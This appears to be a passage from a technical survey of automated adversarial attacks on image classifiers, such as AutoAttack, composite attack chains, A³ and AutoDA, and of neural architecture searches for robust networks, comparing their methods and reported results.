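$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\big)$$

where z^{k+1} is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach and Π again moves values back inside the budget.

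APGD decides whether to halve the step at fixed checkpoints, which grow closer together. With 100 steps they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if either of two things is true:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

At step 22, for instance, APGD keeps its step size only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. When it halves the step size, it returns to the best point found and searches more closely around it. The long first stretch lets the attack explore, and the later stretches refine what it found. APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy and on 35 with the scale-free loss.

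That loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Write m for the highest logit among the wrong classes, and r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for all the logits in order from largest to smallest. Then

$$DLR(x, y) = \frac{m - z_y}{r_1 - r_3}$$

If the correct label has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 8 and 5, the loss is (8 − 10)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4, and adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is positive only when another class has a higher logit than the correct one. The denominator makes the attack favour points where the runner-up is close to the correct label and the third class is well behind, since the label flips most easily there.

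A targeted version for one chosen wrong class t has numerator z_t − z_y and denominator r₁ − (r₃ + r₄)/2. With the old denominator, the ratio would be a constant −1 whenever the target was the third-ranked class, so its gradient would be zero.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with settings that never change:

- APGD on cross-entropy, for 100 steps without restarts;
- APGD on the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes;
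- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), also against nine classes, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label instead of the highest loss within a budget;
- Square Attack, which changes randomly placed square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries to the network and no gradients.

A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The next table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four CIFAR-10 defences at a budget of about 8/255: Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the one by Atzmon and colleagues, and the 2020 defences by Pang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues. The last column gives the figure from each defence's own paper.

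| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Pang | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

No single attack is safe to rely on. Square Attack is the weakest on Mądry's network and the strongest on Xiao's, where FAB breaks no pictures. A combination of attacks can also break more pictures than its strongest member does alone, because different attacks break different pictures.

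Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, all from recent papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the papers had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. In the one exception, it came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps. For defences that add randomness, they averaged the gradient over 20 passes at each step, and accuracy fell below the reported figure every time.

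AutoAttack became the reference test mainly because its settings are fixed. This makes results from different papers comparable, and the designer of a defence cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly. Croce also helped to build RobustBench, whose leaderboard for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks uses AutoAttack. He and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test rather than the ultimate attack, since a defence may have a weakness that none of the four attacks exploits.

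### Chains of attacks

AutoAttack runs its attacks independently. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (CAA; Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead runs attacks in a chain, starting each one from the picture that the previous one produced. An early attack can bring the picture close to the point where the classifier's label flips, which makes it easier for the next attack to succeed. In one example from the paper, an attack that rotates and shifts the picture, followed by FGSM, caused a 26% higher error rate than an ensemble of the same two attacks.

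The search builds a chain from a pool of known attacks. For ℓ∞ budgets the pool holds six, including FGSM, PGD and MultiTargeted, a version of PGD that aims at each wrong class in turn. A seventh option does nothing, so the search can also find shorter chains. Every attack in the chain has a magnitude and a number of steps, each with eight possible values. That makes 8 × 8 × 7 = 448 options per position and about 90 million chains of length three. The search does not include the step size, because the attacks that need one set it adaptively, following Croce and Hein.

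Chaining attacks could exceed the budget, since each attack adds its own change. Mao and colleagues therefore re-project the picture after every attack. Suppose the red value is again 120 and the budget is 8. If the first attack moves the value to 128 and the second to 133, re-projection clips it back to 128. For an ℓ2 budget, re-projection shrinks the whole change until it fits.

The search has two objectives, to fool as many pictures as possible and to use few gradient computations. For a chain s with N attacks of t_i steps each, Mao and colleagues combine them into one number to minimise:

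$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\sum_{x} \big[F(s(x)) \neq y\big] + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i$$

The bracket counts 1 for every picture the network F gets wrong after the attack. For ℓ∞ attacks, α is 10e−4, which taken literally is 0.001. At that value, 1,000 attack steps weigh as much as one fooled picture out of the 4,000 used in the search, so speed is little more than a tie-breaker.

The search uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm designed for problems with several objectives. NSGA-II normally keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on every objective at once, but here the formula has already merged the two objectives into one. The search starts with 20 random chains. In each of 40 generations, it picks good chains as parents, swaps parts between them and makes random changes to produce ten new chains. The whole search covered roughly 420 chains and took three GPU days. The best chain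 for a CIFAR-10 network ran MultiTargeted for 50 steps, MultiTargeted again for 25, and then PGD for 125 steps on the Carlini-Wagner loss, which is the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. MultiTargeted computes a gradient for each of nine classes at every step, so the chain's 200 steps need 800 gradient computations, though the formula above counts only the 200 steps.

Mao and colleagues also tried other optimisers. NSGA-II reduced accuracy to 49.2%, Bayesian optimisation to 50.0%, reinforcement learning to 51.4% and random search to 52.1%. Random search tried only 100 chains and ran for eight hours, about a ninth of NSGA-II's time, so its weaker result may be partly due to the smaller search.

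They tested CAA on 11 defences. On the seven CIFAR-10 defences with an ℓ∞ budget, chains searched for each defence lowered accuracy by 0.07 to 0.87 points more than AutoAttack did. On ImageNet the gains were 0.2 to 2.3 points, measured on 1,000 pictures, so the largest is about 23 pictures. The difference in compute is larger, with CAA using 800 gradient computations against AutoAttack's 4,850. Two further defences, built to resist attacks with no limit on the size of the change, classified nearly every picture correctly under each attack in the pool on its own. Chains of the same attacks, such as fog twice followed by a gradient-free attack, reduced their accuracy to around zero.

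### Attacks fitted to the defence

An expert trying to break a new defence often does more than choose among known attacks, and may replace the loss or remove the part of the network that blocks gradients. An attack designed this way for one defence is called an adaptive attack. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) introduces Adaptive AutoAttack (A³), a tool with a three-part search space built from the techniques that experts reuse.

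One part holds eight basic attacks with their settings. Another holds five loss functions, including cross-entropy, DLR, and a hinge loss on the gap between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong one. Most of the losses can be computed on either logits or probabilities, and can be used to push the classifier toward any wrong label or a particular one.

The remaining part changes the network itself. A³ can delete a layer whose input and output have the same size. It can also keep a layer when computing the output but replace it with something smoother when computing the gradient, a technique called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). For example, a defence may compress each picture as a JPEG before classifying it, and the rounding in JPEG has no useful gradient. BPDA can compute a usable gradient by treating the compression as if it left the picture unchanged. The substitute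 has to suit the layer. Against a defence that encodes pixel values non-linearly, treating the encoding as if it changed nothing left 18.5% accuracy, while using a small two-layer network trained to imitate it left 3.7%. A³ uses the altered network only to generate candidate pictures, and a candidate counts only if it also fools the original network.

The search first runs APGD with cross-entropy on every possible alteration of the network and keeps the best one. It then looks for three attacks in turn:

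1. A statistical model of past results proposes 64 configurations, and A³ tries each on 100 pictures.
2. It keeps the best 16 and tries them on 200 pictures, then the best four on 400, and keeps the winner.
3. It runs the winner on all the pictures, removes those it breaks, and searches for the next attack on the survivors.

Each round runs 11,200 attacks on single images, compared with 640,000 if all 64 configurations ran on the full test set of 10,000. Since the second attack runs only on images where the first failed, the search favours attacks that complement each other.

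Yao and colleagues tested A³ on 24 defences. To make the comparison fair, they added BPDA to AutoAttack where a defence had layers without gradients. On ten defences, A³ found between 3.0 and 50.8 percentage points more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14 it was roughly as strong and usually faster. The two largest gains needed extra compute. The gain of 50.8 points took a sequence of eight attacks, while the standard sequence of three gained 38.1. The second-largest gain lowered a defence's accuracy from 64.9% under AutoAttack to 17.7%, but only when each attack could take 30 seconds per picture. With the normal time limit, accuracy was 63.6%. The attack found in the longer search took 38 hours to run.

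A³'s gains over AutoAttack were very uneven. Five of the defences were among the strongest adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, and on these A³ gained at most 0.08 points. Its large gains came on defences with randomness, obstructed gradients or a detector that rejects suspicious images. Mao and colleagues' small gains on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. A search over known techniques finds little that AutoAttack misses on ordinary adversarially trained networks, which are what most searches for robust architectures produce.

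### Searching for whole programs

A more basic approach is to build the attack itself from simple arithmetic operations. *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2021) did this for the hardest setting, where the attacker sees only the label the network returns. Earlier attacks of this type lacked gradients and scores, so they relied heavily on heuristics.

Their system, AutoDA, keeps the outer loop of an existing method. The attack starts from a heavily altered picture x that the network already gets wrong. It repeatedly proposes a new picture and accepts it if the network is still wrong and the new picture is closer to the original x₀ in ℓ2 distance. AutoDA searches only for the function that makes the proposal, which it writes in a small language with ten kinds of operation, such as adding two vectors, multiplying a vector by a number and taking a norm. The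 inputs are x, x₀, a vector n of random Gaussian noise and one adjustable number s, which controls the step. Programs can be up to 20 operations long.

Random search generated about 125 billion programs in 50 runs of two hours each on one GPU. Four techniques made this feasible. The generator was more likely to produce programs that used most of their intermediate results, and every program began with the distance and direction from x to x₀ already computed. Two quick checks on a CPU discarded programs that ignored one of the inputs or produced an image no closer to the original. These checks removed 99.97% of the programs before they reached a GPU.

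The surviving programs attacked a small, fast classifier that only told aeroplanes from cars and could process 60,000 pictures a second. Each program ran for 100 rounds on one picture. The best of every 150 then ran for 10,000 rounds on ten pictures. The final score was the remaining distance as a share of the starting distance.

The winner has only ten operations. With d for the distance between x and x₀ and u for the unit vector from x to x₀, it proposes

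$$x' = x + (a + b)(x_0 - x) - d\,s\,n, \qquad a = s^2\|n\|^2, \quad b = s\,(u \cdot n)$$

This moves part of the way towards the original and adds noise. The new distance is d√(1 − a + a² − b²), which is smaller than d whenever a is below 1. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so with s = 0.01, a is about 0.31 and a successful proposal shortens the distance by about 11%. On ImageNet pictures with 268,203 values, the same s makes a about 27 and the proposal overshoots. This explains why Fu and colleagues found that their programs failed the distance check on ImageNet until they reduced s to 0.001, which brings a back to about 0.27.

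Fu and colleagues then tried the two best programs on much larger networks, two of them adversarially trained. Below 5,000 queries, both programs beat three human-designed attacks by a wide margin. Above 5,000, they did slightly worse than one of the three, Sign-OPT. With 20,000 queries on an adversarially trained network, Sign-OPT succeeded on 60.3% of pictures and the best AutoDA program on 57.4%. The work covers only ℓ2 distance, and Fu and colleagues expect ℓ∞ to need a different language.

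### Measuring the strength of attacks

Papers that propose new attacks usually present evidence that they beat older ones, but the comparisons use different networks, budgets and amounts of compute. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks, all under the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture.

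Their score covers a range of budgets. Plot robust accuracy against ε and take the area A under the curve, from zero to the budget ε₀ at which the best known attack breaks every picture. For an attack on a network with clean accuracy ρ, the score is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{attack}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{best}}$$

If ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 0.1, the rectangle ρε₀ has an area of 0.09. If the area under an attack's curve is 0.04 and the area under the best curve is 0.03, the attack scores (0.09 − 0.04)/(0.09 − 0.03), or 83%. The "best" curve uses the smallest successful change that any of the tested attacks found for each picture. A score of 100% therefore means that an attack matches the best results in the benchmark, though even smaller successful changes may exist.

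On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit, targeted APGD scored 97.6% and plain APGD 97.5%, higher than every other attack. The weakest version of FGSM scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100% under any norm, which supports combining several attacks. Cinà and colleagues also found that none of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size.

The same attack can perform very differently in different software. On ImageNet with an ℓ∞ limit, APGD scored 97.0% in the library AdvLib and 39.1% in the original code. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and the original code uses cross-entropy, but this may not fully explain the gap, since the two versions performed similarly on CIFAR-10. Under an ℓ1 limit, the ART library's APGD scored about 26%, against 90.9% for the original, because ART restarts the attack five times and uses up its passes before it can try smaller budgets. Cinà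 and colleagues also found programming errors that made some attacks crash. A search that takes its building blocks from such libraries can have the same faults.

### Language models as attackers

Language models can in principle read a defence's code, find its weak point and write an attack for it, as an expert does. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how well they do this for defences against adversarial examples. The agent that did best on simple, homework-style defences broke 75% of them but only 13% of real-world defences. A more capable language model broke 21% of the real-world defences and 54% of the homework-style ones.

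The opposite rankings suggest that success on tidy exercises is a poor predictor of success on research code. The figures date from March 2025, and language models have become much better at programming since, so the figures are weak evidence of what an agent could do now. Unlike A³, an agent doesn't need anyone to list its options in advance, so it could in principle write an attack that no existing search space contains.

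### What a search can miss

Every other method here draws on a fixed list of parts, and so does A3D's attack search. Yao and colleagues call their own space "inherently incomplete", and two of their tests show the effect of missing techniques. An earlier study had reduced one defence to 0.16% accuracy with NES, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. When Yao and colleagues removed NES from the search, A³ found a substitute that left 2.31% accuracy. On another defence, an expert's attack that interpolates between the original picture and an adversarial one left 0%, while A³, which lacked this technique, left 3.07%. A³ came close both times because other techniques in its list happened to work nearly as well. If a defence has a weakness that nothing in the list exploits, the search will give it a high robust accuracy despite that weakness.

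An attack tuned on one network also has to work on others. Mao and colleagues took the chain they had found on one adversarially trained ResNet-50 and used it on six other adversarially trained networks with different architectures or datasets. It beat AutoAttack on all six by 0.2 to 0.5 points, and a fresh search on each network gained at most another 0.17. When the attacker could not compute gradients on the target and had to build the adversarial images on a source model, the search selected FGSM followed by gentler methods instead of the strongest attacks, and its gains over a simple ensemble were under one point.

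Attacks transfer much less reliably between different kinds of defence, and Mao and colleagues say that nothing guarantees they will. Three of the defences that Yao and colleagues tested reject suspicious pictures. Against one, A³ succeeded with a hinge loss on probabilities, which pushes the network into confident mistakes. Against another, it succeeded with a relatively weak attack, because the detector caught overconfident predictions. An attack tuned on either network would probably do badly on the other. Candidates in a search for robust architectures usually share a training method, so one attack has a fair chance of working on all of them unless some contain operations that obstruct gradients.

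## Searching automatically for robust architectures

Most searches for robust architectures reuse the cells and the supernet of DARTS or a similar method. They differ mainly in how they evaluate a candidate. Some attack it and count how many images it still labels correctly, while others run no attack and penalise it for a steep or sharply curved loss. The best-known methods date from 2020 to 2024. Later work has mostly focused on small networks and less restricted search spaces.

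### Attacking sampled candidates

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, needed many adversarially trained networks to find out which wiring patterns make a network robust. Their cell has the same 14 connections as the DARTS cell, but each connection offers only a 3×3 separable convolution and a skip connection. A connection may use either, both or neither, which gives 2²⁸, or about 270 million, possible cells. Offering only two operations reduces the computation needed for adversarial training.

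The search has four steps:

1. Train the supernet adversarially. For each batch of pictures, pick a random sub-network, build 7-step PGD examples against it and update its weights on them.
2. Draw 1,000 sub-networks at random, each with the weights it inherits from the supernet.
3. Fine-tune each one with three more epochs of adversarial training.
4. Attack each one with PGD on validation pictures and record its robust accuracy.

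The shared weights have to work for every sub-network at once, and the third step, a few epochs of individual training, raised robust accuracy considerably. Afterwards the 1,000 networks averaged 50.3%, although many fell well below that.

Guo and colleagues then compared the 300 most robust networks with the 300 least robust. A linear classifier given only which operations were switched on separated the two groups with 98.7% accuracy. Almost all of its 28 weights were positive, so adding nearly any operation anywhere made a network more likely to be in the robust group. The researchers define density as the share of possible operations that the cell uses, and report that it correlates strongly with robust accuracy. The 98.7% figure overstates how well density predicts robustness, because it is accuracy on the classifier's own training data and the comparison leaves out the 400 networks in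 the middle. Density also rises with network size in this search space, because each extra convolution adds weights.

To separate the effects of number and position, they fixed the number of convolutions and varied only their position. With a small or moderate number of convolutions, networks were more robust when more of the convolutions sat between neighbouring nodes instead of on connections that jump over a node. With 11 or more, the effect was no longer obvious.

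Guo and colleagues also let every cell in the network differ, which makes the search space too large to sample well. To discard weak candidates before fine-tuning, they compared how each cell transforms a clean picture and its attacked version, using the flow of solution procedure (FSP) matrix. This matrix multiplies each input channel of a cell by each output channel and averages over the picture. In a sample of 50 networks, those whose FSP matrices changed more under attack in the deeper cells also lost more accuracy under attack. RobNet-free, a network picked with this filter, had 52.6% accuracy under 100-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. DenseNet-121, the best human-designed network tested, had 47.5%. Both networks received the same 7-step adversarial training. Guo and colleagues describe RobNet-free as a representative network, not the best in the space. They don't report how many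 GPU days the search took.

### Evolving networks with standard training

Evolutionary searches can also score candidate architectures by how well they withstand attacks. Two early searches, R-NAS and RoCo-NAS, saved compute by testing every candidate on adversarial examples made in advance on other networks. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) consider this test too weak, so in *NERO-Net* they attack each candidate directly. They also train the candidates only on ordinary images, because they want to measure the architecture's own contribution to robustness and think adversarial training hides it.

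Their search space is much less constrained than a cell-based one. A network can have up to 30 feature-extraction blocks, each taking its input from any of the five before it, and evolution also chooses filter counts, activation functions and training settings. The search starts from NSGA-Net, an architecture from an earlier evolutionary search, and mutated copies of it. In each of 100 generations, it produces four mutated offspring of the current best network. Each offspring trains for 10 minutes, or up to 30 if a mutation extends its time, so training in each of the five runs could take up to eight days.

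A candidate's fitness combines clean accuracy C with adversarial accuracy A under FGSM at 8/255:

$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C \times A}{C + \beta^2 A}, \qquad \beta = 4$$

A counts only the pictures that the network labelled correctly before the attack, so a network can score well by calling almost every picture a cat. It is right about few pictures but hard to fool on those. Valentim and colleagues therefore penalise any network that gives more than 90% of pictures the same label. They also score networks on clean accuracy alone until the population averages 80%.

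The chosen β gives clean accuracy more weight than adversarial accuracy. The best network found had a clean accuracy C of 87.49% and an adversarial accuracy A of 33.25%, for a fitness of 0.798. Adding ten percentage points to A would raise the fitness to 0.825, compared with 0.875 for adding ten to C.

Valentim and colleagues chose FGSM partly because PGD would reduce every candidate's accuracy to nearly zero, giving evolution no basis for selection. Their final tests support this. After longer standard training, the best network correctly labelled 44.8% of all test pictures under FGSM, compared with 38.0% for NSGA-Net. Under 20-step PGD, it still correctly labelled 0.13% of the pictures it had classified correctly before the attack, and NSGA-Net labelled none of its own correctly.

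They then trained both networks adversarially with 7-step PGD, and the order reversed. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the evolved network correctly classified 33.96% of all test pictures, and NSGA-Net, the architecture that evolution started from, about 40%. (The 40% in the paper's abstract is the evolved network's accuracy on pictures it had labelled correctly before the attack.) Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the evolved network was ahead by about ten points on correctly classified pictures. Valentim and colleagues suspect that the training recipe suits small networks, since the evolved one has 26.7 million parameters and NSGA-Net 3.4 million. That may be part of the explanation, but the result is still a reason not to select architectures by FGSM accuracy after standard training.

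### Bounding how far the output can move

The smoothness methods do without attacks during the search, which makes them attractive for differentiable search. Hosseini, Yang and Xie (2020), in *DSRNA*, subtract a robustness score R from the usual validation loss:

$$\min_\alpha \sum_i L(w^*(\alpha), \alpha, x_i^{val}) - \gamma\, R(w^*(\alpha), \alpha, x_i^{val}), \qquad \gamma = 0.01$$

The weights w* come from standard training, approximated as in DARTS by a single training step. Hosseini and colleagues propose two versions of R.

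The first version, DSRNA-CB, uses a certified bound. For each building block it finds two linear functions that the block's output can never cross:

$$A_L * \Phi_{in} + B_L \;\le\; \Phi_{out} \;\le\; A_U * \Phi_{in} + B_U$$

A convolution is already linear, and so is batch normalization once its mean and variance are fixed, so only the activation function needs linear bounds. A ReLU, for example, returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. If its input z can range from −1 to 3, its output always lies between 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75. DSRNA-CB multiplies each block's bounds by the block's architecture score and composes them through the cell, which yields bounds on the whole network's output. The composed lower bound is R, which the search can differentiate with respect to the scores. Each block adds some slack, so the bound is looser for deeper networks.

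The second version, DSRNA-Jacobian, is cheaper. With J_k(x) for the row of the Jacobian that belongs to output k, Hölder's inequality caps the approximate movement of that output for any input change of size up to δ:

$$R = -\frac{\delta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|J_k(x_i)\|_q$$

Here N is the number of images, K is the number of outputs, and q is 1 for an ℓ∞ budget and 2 for an ℓ2 budget. If the ℓ1 norm of J_k averages 20 and δ is 8/255, an output can move by at most about 0.63. For a deep network this bound is only approximate.

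DSRNA-CB took four GPU days on CIFAR-10. For DSRNA-Jacobian, the paper gives 0.4 GPU days in its text and 1.0 in a table. Hosseini and colleagues report that the resulting networks kept 59.9% and 59.5% accuracy under 100-step PGD at about 8/255. Their best baseline, PC-DARTS-ADV, which adds adversarial perturbations to the architecture scores during the search, kept 56.8%.

These figures are doubtful. In the paper, the final networks get 600 epochs of ordinary training, with no mention of adversarial examples, and reach about 97.5% clean accuracy. Networks trained this way normally drop to around zero accuracy under PGD, as NERO-Net and NSGA-Net did. Either Hosseini and colleagues trained the attacked networks differently, or gradient masking made PGD fail. Their FGSM comparison is also uneven, because they attack their own networks with a budget of 2/255 but list FGSM figures for RobNet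 that are identical to those Guo and colleagues measured at 8/255.

Hosseini and colleagues also claim that maximising R directly guarantees robust architectures. However, the bound applies to the blended network with its weights from the search, and the final network has fewer operations and new weights. They recomputed certified bounds for the final networks. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.0049 under an ℓ∞ limit, or about 1.2/255, compared with 1.0/255 for PC-DARTS-ADV. This improves on the baseline but is far below the attacks' budget of 8/255.

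RACL, from Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, constrains the architecture scores themselves in order to lower the network's Lipschitz constant. The link between the two is easiest to see on one connection of a DARTS supernet. Its output is a blend of operations with shares s_o, so its Lipschitz constant is at most

$$K \le \sum_o s_o K_o$$

where K_o is the constant of operation o. A skip connection has a constant of 1. If a convolution has a constant of 3 and the two split the connection equally, the bound is 2. If the skip connection's share rises to 80%, the bound falls to 1.4. Left to itself, such a constraint rewards operations that do very little, and the accuracy term in the search has to push back.

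### Penalising curvature

In *AdvRush*, Mok, Na and colleagues (2021) measure how sharply the loss curves as the image changes, using the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H. They justify this measure with a theorem by Zhao and colleagues. Under this theorem, the worst-case loss within a small perturbation budget rises and falls with the largest eigenvalue if the clean loss stays constant, the loss is close to quadratic within the budget, and the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature.

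The theorem covers different weights for a single architecture, on a path between its weights after standard training and its weights after adversarial training. AdvRush uses the eigenvalue to compare different architectures, all with standard training, whose clean losses may differ. The theorem makes the idea plausible but does not prove that it works across architectures.

The search runs as follows. For the first 50 epochs it is ordinary DARTS. For the last ten, the architecture scores follow the gradient of

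$$L_{val}(w, \alpha) + \gamma\, L_\lambda(w, \alpha), \qquad \gamma = 0.01$$

where L_λ approximates the largest eigenvalue, while the weights continue to minimise the ordinary training loss. An approximation is necessary because the Hessian for a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072², or about 9.4 million, entries. The standard shortcut measures the curvature along one direction z from two gradients taken a small distance h apart:

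$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h}$$

This needs one extra gradient instead of the whole matrix, so it takes much less computation than a seven-step inner attack. AdvRush never trains a candidate adversarially during the search.

After 7-step adversarial training, the AdvRush network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 50.04% under AutoAttack at 8/255, which Mok and colleagues put 3.04 points above RobNet-free. The paper's supplement gives a better measure of what the curvature penalty adds, because it repeats the same 60-epoch search without the penalty. The resulting plain DARTS network kept 52.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 53.1% for the AdvRush network, so the penalty accounts for about one point.

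They also varied its strength, γ. Raising γ in steps from 0.001 to 0.1 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD every time, from 52.7% to 53.7%. Under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack, accuracy peaked at the middle value of γ and was about 49.1% at both ends. All the differences are within a percentage point.

The supplement includes a third variant, which trains both the supernet's weights and the architecture scores on PGD examples. Although this is the most direct method, it produced the worst network of the three, with 46.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Guo and colleagues had trained their supernet adversarially with good results, but they sampled one sub-network at a time instead of optimising continuous scores.

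### Many budgets, new layouts and small networks

All of these searches target a single kind of threat, usually an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. This is risky because Tang and colleagues found that the robustness ranking of two networks can reverse when the budget moves from 0.5/255 to 2/255. *Neural Architecture Search for Wide Spectrum Adversarial Robustness* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced Wsr-NAS, which searches over many attack strengths at once. Running a full attack at every strength would multiply the computation, so Wsr-NAS trains a lightweight noise estimator to predict the perturbations for different strengths. Where the estimator's noise is weaker than a real attack's, the search will overestimate the candidates' robustness.

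Ou, Feng and Sun (2024), in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, changed the layout of the network. DARTS stacks copies of one normal cell from the input to the output, with reduction cells one third and two thirds of the way along. Their method, ARNAS, searches for two normal cells instead. Copies of the "accurate cell" fill the network up to the second reduction cell, and copies of the "robust cell" fill the rest. Networks usually double the number of filters at each reduction cell, in proportions 1-2-4, but ARNAS uses 1-2-2.

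The search itself trains the supernet on 7-step PGD examples and adjusts the architecture scores to lower two validation losses, one on clean pictures and one on attacked pictures. Adding two objectives with a fixed coefficient, as DSRNA and AdvRush do with their γ, can improve one while making the other worse. Ou and colleagues use the multiple gradient descent algorithm, which recalculates the balance at every step. With θ for the gradient of the clean loss and θ̄ for that of the attacked loss (scaled by 0.1), the share of the clean loss is

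$$\gamma^* = \max\left(\min\left(\frac{(\bar\theta - \theta)^\top \bar\theta}{\|\theta - \bar\theta\|^2},\, 1\right),\, 0\right)$$

Suppose there are two architecture scores, and the gradients of the two losses are θ = (1, 4) and, for the attacked loss, θ̄ = (1, −1). The plain sum is (2, 3), and a small step against it raises the attacked loss because its dot product with θ̄ is negative. The formula gives γ* = 5/25 = 0.2, so the blend 0.2θ + 0.8θ̄ is (1, 0), and a small step against it lowers both losses equally. If the two gradients were exactly opposed, the blend would be zero and the scores would not move.

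The final ARNAS network scored 85.9% on clean images and 52.66% under AutoAttack. Ou and colleagues' ablations suggest that most of the gain came from the filter counts. With a single normal cell and 1-2-4 filters, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 51.8%. Using two different cells raised it to 52.4%, and switching to 1-2-2 filters raised it to 55.9%.

The 1-2-2 proportions also mean the network needs more computation. ARNAS starts with 64 filters, so its three stages have 64, 128 and 128, while those of a typical DARTS network have 36, 72 and 144. The early stages process larger versions of the picture, so each filter there requires more arithmetic. ARNAS takes 1.27 billion operations to classify one picture and DARTS takes 0.55 billion, although their parameter counts are much closer, at 4.5 and 3.3 million. Ou and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the amount of computation as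 well as the number of parameters. Another possible explanation is that ARNAS did better partly because it is a bigger network.

ARNAS did not keep its advantage on every dataset. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, its accuracy was 50.0% under FGSM but 21.5% under 20-step PGD. P-DARTS, a variant of DARTS that deepens the network during the search, reached 22.7% under the same PGD attack.

Later work has tried to make robust networks small enough for phones and embedded devices. In *LRNAS*, Feng, Lv and colleagues (2025) estimate how much each component in the search space contributes, then greedily add the useful ones while limiting the network's size. They report that the resulting network is more accurate and more robust than other lightweight designs. In *ProARD*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) avoid retraining by training one supernet with more than 10¹⁹ sub-networks. They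 train the largest sub-network adversarially and make the smaller ones imitate it. An evolutionary search then picks a sub-network for each device, using a small predictor trained on the measured accuracy of 2,000 sub-networks.

Mousavi and colleagues found that the order in which sub-networks are trained matters a great deal. When they sampled sub-networks at random, as Guo and colleagues had, even the most accurate one had about 13 points lower clean accuracy than a ResNet-50 trained on its own. Starting with large sub-networks and gradually allowing smaller ones closed the gap. On CIFAR-10, the chosen network, with about 25 million parameters, kept 54.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, against 52.6% for a ResNet-50 trained separately to imitate a robust WideResNet. On CIFAR-100 the chosen network was slightly worse, with 25.9% against 26.5%. They estimated that their method reduces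 training computation for 50 devices by a factor of 60. They tested only with FGSM and 20-step PGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack would probably be lower.

*HERCULES*, a survey by Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2026), treats robustness as one of three goals for architecture search, along with efficiency and the ability to learn new tasks over time. They write that most existing searches pursue these goals separately.

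### The searches on a common test

Each of these papers uses its own baselines, so their reported gains are not directly comparable. Ou and colleagues compare several of the networks in one table, all with 7-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255. The figures in the next table are percentages, except for the parameter counts.

| Network | What guided the search | Parameters (millions) | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
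|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | Clean loss | 3.3 | 85.2 | 50.5 | 46.8 |
| P-DARTS | Clean loss | 3.4 | 85.4 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| RobNet-free | Accuracy under PGD | 5.6 | 85.0 | 52.1 | 48.6 |
| DSRNA | Certified or Jacobian bound | 2.0 | 80.9 | 49.1 | 44.9 |
| RACL | Lipschitz constant | 3.6 | 84.0 | 52.1 | 48.6 |
| AdvRush | Curvature | 4.2 | 85.6 | 52.8 | 49.3 |
| ARNAS | Clean and attacked loss | 4.5 | 85.9 | 55.9 | 52.7 |

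P-DARTS, which does not optimize for robustness, comes within 0.1 points of RobNet-free and RACL under AutoAttack and within one point of AdvRush. DSRNA does worse than plain DARTS, though its network is also the smallest in the comparison. ABanditNAS, another search for robust architectures, kept 81.3% accuracy under FGSM but only 16.0% under AutoAttack.

Differences of about a point in this table mean little, because AutoAttack results for the same architecture vary by about that much between papers. RobNet-free scores 48.6% here and 47.0% according to Mok and colleagues, and AdvRush scores 49.3% here and 50.0% in its own paper. The P-DARTS row matches the AdvRush supplement to the second decimal, so Ou and colleagues may not have retrained every network.

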